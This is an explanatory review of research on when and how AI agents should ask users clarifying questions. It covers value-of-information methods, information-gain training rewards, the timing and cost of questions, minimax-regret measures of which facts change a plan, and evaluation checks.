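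Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions. With GPT-5.4-mini, agents that maximized information, or asked until their uncertainty fell below a threshold, gave nearly as many correct answers as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. In simulated cooking tasks, where users had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of preferences. A model that other researchers had trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many. Extra reasoning did not replace REVOIR's calculation, because GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at higher reasoning settings when it decided for itself whether to ask.

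CIGAsk, from Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, prices only the uncertainty, and does so during training. A fixed copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply, and the reward for the question is proportional to

log P(correct answer | reply) − log P(correct answer | no reply).

If the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the difference in log probability is log 3, or about 1.1. The model also gets a fixed bonus for asking about a request that the training data marks as ambiguous, and a penalty of the same size for not asking about an ambiguous request or for asking about a clear one. Neither part of the reward depends on the stakes, so the model gets as much for clarifying the year in a homework exercise as in a tax return.

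Li and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on questions about financial tables. It scored 0.795 for overlap with the correct answers, up from 0.581 before this stage of training, when it never asked anything. The score was 0.744 without the information reward and 0.736 without the bonus. The trained model asked questions about 87% of ambiguous requests and 26% of clear ones. Only 16% of the requests in this collection are ambiguous, so about three in five of its questions would concern clear requests.

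*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar reward to agents that use tools, such as a shop's order system. After each tool call, a separate small model checks whether the result reveals a gap in the instructions and, if so, asks the user. Its training reward for asking is the increase in the probability the model assigns to the user's true goal, and its reward for staying silent is 0. This reward also accounts only for uncertainty. Across five agents, average success rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with 0.3 extra steps per task.

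The questions may have been good even though the gain was small. One agent succeeded on 15.4% of tasks with vague instructions, 17.8% with the trained questioner, and only 18% with complete instructions from the start, so most of its failures had nothing to do with missing information. Deng and colleagues also varied the maximum number of questions and found that success peaked at a moderate limit, probably because redundant exchanges distracted the agent.

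The simplest approach is a rule in the prompt. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, a 2026 paper, the model rates how vague the request is on a scale from 0 to 1 and must ask if the rating reaches a threshold. This rule takes almost no computing, but someone has to choose a new threshold whenever the stakes change. Rewards for information seem most useful for teaching a model to ask specific questions. When the stakes vary, a deployed agent still needs something like REVOIR to decide whether to ask at all.

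### Late questions and busy users

An answer is less useful if the agent has already acted on a wrong guess. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed information from task instructions and supplied it at set points while the agents worked. On one set of tool-use tasks with an unclear goal, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded was 0.40 without the information, 0.78 if it came a tenth of the way through, 0.50 at three tenths, and 0.39 at seven tenths. Information about which data to use stayed useful until about halfway through, perhaps because agents could find some of it themselves.

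Models don't seem to take this into account. In 300 further sessions where the agents were free to ask, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude 50%, by which time an answer about the goal had lost most of its value.

The query cost also depends on what else the user is doing. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study several agents that share one person. One agent's question can delay the answers that others need. If it holds up another task for five minutes, and each minute of delay costs 0.02, it adds 0.1 to c. But an agent with other work to do may be better off asking early, because the person can reply while it works. It can also keep searching for the answer and withdraw the question if the search succeeds. Wang and colleagues estimate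 how much each pair of tasks would delay each other and use this to decide which agent asks and when. In 864 simulated cases, their method reduced total costs by 18–31% on average compared with three standard rules.

Questions also differ in how much effort they take. Zhang and colleagues give each question a penalty of one unit, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if the agent could have avoided it. When human annotators compared conversations with equal numbers of questions, they judged the one with the higher penalty more tiring in 75% of the cases where they saw a difference.

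By this measure, a limit of three questions per task looks sensible for many users. Questions beyond that limit added only about 1.8 points of reward per unit of effort, on a 100-point scale, so a user who would give up two points to avoid one unit of effort is better off with the limit. Limits of one to three questions kept 86–94% of the total reward but only 49–80% of the reward that asking adds, because agents that never ask already earn much of the total.

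### Measuring which facts change the plan

None of these measurements shows whether a particular question was worth asking. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses an optimization solver to determine this in Ask2Decide, a set of 43 planning tasks. The agent has to schedule drivers, assign nurses or solve a similar problem from incomplete records. An operator knows the missing facts, such as that a van has to be back early today.

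The solver first scores each plan. The loss ℓ(x; θ) of plan x in situation θ is 1 if nobody could carry out the plan. Otherwise it is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, up to a maximum of 1. If θ₀ is the situation without a certain fact and θ₁ is the situation with it, the value of the fact is

minₓ max{ℓ(x; θ₀), ℓ(x; θ₁)}.

This is the minimax regret, the loss that even the safest plan can incur if the agent doesn't know which situation it is in. It is zero when one plan is best in both situations.

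In the running example, suppose the agent must keep one action for all ten rounds, and measure its loss as a fraction of the best possible reward. If the new action is good, choosing the old one earns 5 instead of 10, a loss of 0.5. If the new action is bad, choosing it earns 0 instead of 5, a loss of 1. The old action is therefore the safest plan, and knowing whether the new action is good is worth 0.5. An agent that uses the maximin rule and knows nothing about the new action values this knowledge at 0, because it ignores missed gains. Minimax regret includes missed gains but doesn't use probabilities, so it gives an unlikely possibility as much weight as a likely one. An agent with good prior beliefs might therefore be right not to ask about a fact with a high regret.

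A fact can affect the result without being worth asking about. In a candy-blending task, the records contain an old price for glucose syrup. The best possible profit is $2,800 at the correct price and would have been $3,250 at the old one, but the best blend is the same at both, so learning the correct price is worth 0 to an agent that knows everything else. A change in the price of maltose does alter the best blend, and learning about it is worth 0.093.

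The value of a fact also depends on what else the agent knows. In a task with two vans that pick up passengers, one van has to return by 10:00 instead of 11:40. Knowing this is worth 0.353 to an agent that has only the records, but 0.007 to one that knows all the other missing facts. Knowing that each ride has a 25-minute limit is worth 0 to the first agent and 0.141 to the second. So an agent that values facts one at a time, starting from the records, would not ask about the limit.

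Tang and colleagues also include "twins", each of which is the same kind of fact as a relevant one but concerns a different object and doesn't change the best plan. In the van task, the twin is that the second van has to be back by 10:40, which sounds just as important as the relevant fact. An agent that asks about everything will learn relevant facts and twins equally often, but one that reasons about its plan should learn relevant facts more often than twins.

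The operator answers only questions about specific objects, so an agent can't get every fact by asking whether there is anything else it should know. The table shows what four models had learned before they submitted their first plan, and how often that plan was impossible to carry out.

| Model | Relevant facts learned | Twins learned | Unworkable first plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52% | 41% | 58% |
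| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 39% | 32% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43% | 38% | 81% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 3% | 0% | 98% |

When the models had all the facts from the start, only 5–28% of their plans were unworkable, so most of the failures came from missing information. The three models that asked regularly showed a weak preference for relevant facts, learning 39–52% of them and 32–41% of the twins. This preference disappeared on 17 larger tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked more questions, about 11 per task, but learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins.

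These percentages come from one run per task, so chance could explain part of the small differences between relevant facts and twins. The rule about specific questions also makes the tasks harder than some real conversations, since a helpful dispatcher would probably answer a general question. The high rate of unworkable plans is much harder to attribute to chance or to this rule.

### How people answer

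Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions, covering 22 of the tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the planner. People wrote shorter replies than a standard simulated user, a language model with a simple prompt. The two differed most in their replies to a wrong plan. People left out the fact that would have corrected the plan in 43% of these replies, often saying only that the plan was wrong, while the simulated user left out that fact in 7%.

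This affected the results in both directions:

| | With people | With the standard simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Unworkable first plans | 32.9% | 48.5% |
| Unworkable final plans | 7.6% | 6.1% |

The simulated user made the agent look worse at asking and slightly better at finishing the task. Tang and colleagues then built another simulated user from the recorded sessions and tested the four models with it. This one leaves out the correcting fact in 48% of replies, much closer to the human rate.

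### Checks for someone judging an agent

An evaluator should first check whether the agent's probabilities match how often it is right. The evaluator can collect cases with known answers and group them by the probability the agent stated. The agent should be right in about nine in ten of the cases where it stated 90%. The evaluator should do this separately for each task. Dong and colleagues found that their models' probabilities were reasonably accurate in the animal game but less so for diagnoses, where mistakes matter more. The evaluator can also compare the agent's current probabilities with the average of those it would state after each possible answer. If they differ much, as in the example with 0.4 and 0.55, the agent's estimates of what questions are worth are unreliable.

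Next, the stakes and the query cost have to be in the same units. Suppose a wrong booking costs the user $200 and a question takes a minute of the user's time, valued at $30 an hour. The question costs $0.50, so it is worth asking if it lowers the chance of a wrong booking by more than 0.25 percentage points. If a designer enters the wrong booking as a loss of 1 and the question as 0.5, the agent will ask only when a question lowers that chance by more than 50 percentage points. Multiplying both numbers by ten should not change the agent's behavior, but raising only the query cost should make it ask fewer questions. GPT-4.1 barely passes this last test in the animal game.

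A method can look good with one simulated user and bad with another. Zhang and colleagues tried a reviewer that compares each proposed question with a record of what the user has already said. With GPT-6-Astra and a limit of one question, the reviewer raised the reward by 11.7 points when simulated users revealed only what the agent asked for, but lowered it by 2.5 points when they followed their original, more forthcoming instructions. The choice of simulated user can also affect training. Deng and colleagues warn that if a simulated user reveals the goal in reply to any vague question, the model learns to ask vague questions. An evaluator should therefore use at least one strict and one forthcoming simulated user, and compare both with some real conversations.

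Finally, the evaluator should check whether the agent asks about facts that change its plan. Without a solver, they can have the agent write its plan once for each possible answer to a question. If the plans are the same, the question was probably unnecessary. They can also add twins to the test and compare how often the agent asks about facts that change its plan and facts that don't. They should score the first plan, because the agent learns from a rejection that something is wrong. GLM-5.3 Flash asked less than one question per task, yet its average loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after users rejected its plans.

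The evaluator also has to count the questions the agent should have asked but didn't. In the shopping tasks of Zhang and colleagues, users had about seven unstated requirements on average, and even agents with no limit on questions learned only 31% of them. An agent that asks one excellent question but misses the other six requirements would score well on question quality and still buy the wrong product.
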